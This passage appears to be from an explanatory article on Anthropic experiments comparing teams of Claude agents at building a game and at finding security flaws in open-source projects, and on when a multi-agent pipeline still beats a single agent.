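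Teams of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. The agents' changes often conflicted and were then abandoned. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files and had little to coordinate. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working on shared files.

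Anthropic also tried different instructions. One version told agents to form teams, another prescribed the teams, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference, and all three versions produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for human players. This suggests that naming a leader is not enough to produce a good game. However, even with a chief executive, the agents were still long-running peers with a shared forum, so the result is only weak evidence about pipelines where a program controls who receives each brief and report.

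A stronger model made a much clearer difference when agents didn't depend on each other's work. Anthropic asked teams of 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The team running Mythos Preview found 266, while the one running Opus 4.8 found 41. An agent that missed a flaw didn't harm the others' work, whereas in the game a bad change could break something another agent had built.

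Even there, it isn't clear how much the agents gained from working together. Independent agents running Mythos Preview found 21 flaws with about a quarter of the tokens, but they were told to search only each project's core code. Within that code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. They mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common, so together they would have found more than either did alone.

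Better models also improve the single agent. If the 45% threshold holds for newer models, a task that needed workers in 2025 may no longer benefit from them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends retesting such assumptions as models improve, because the program around a model often exists to compensate for things an earlier model couldn't do. Whenever a new model comes out, a developer can run one agent on a sample of the pipeline's tasks, with the same total budget, and compare its accuracy and cost with the pipeline's.
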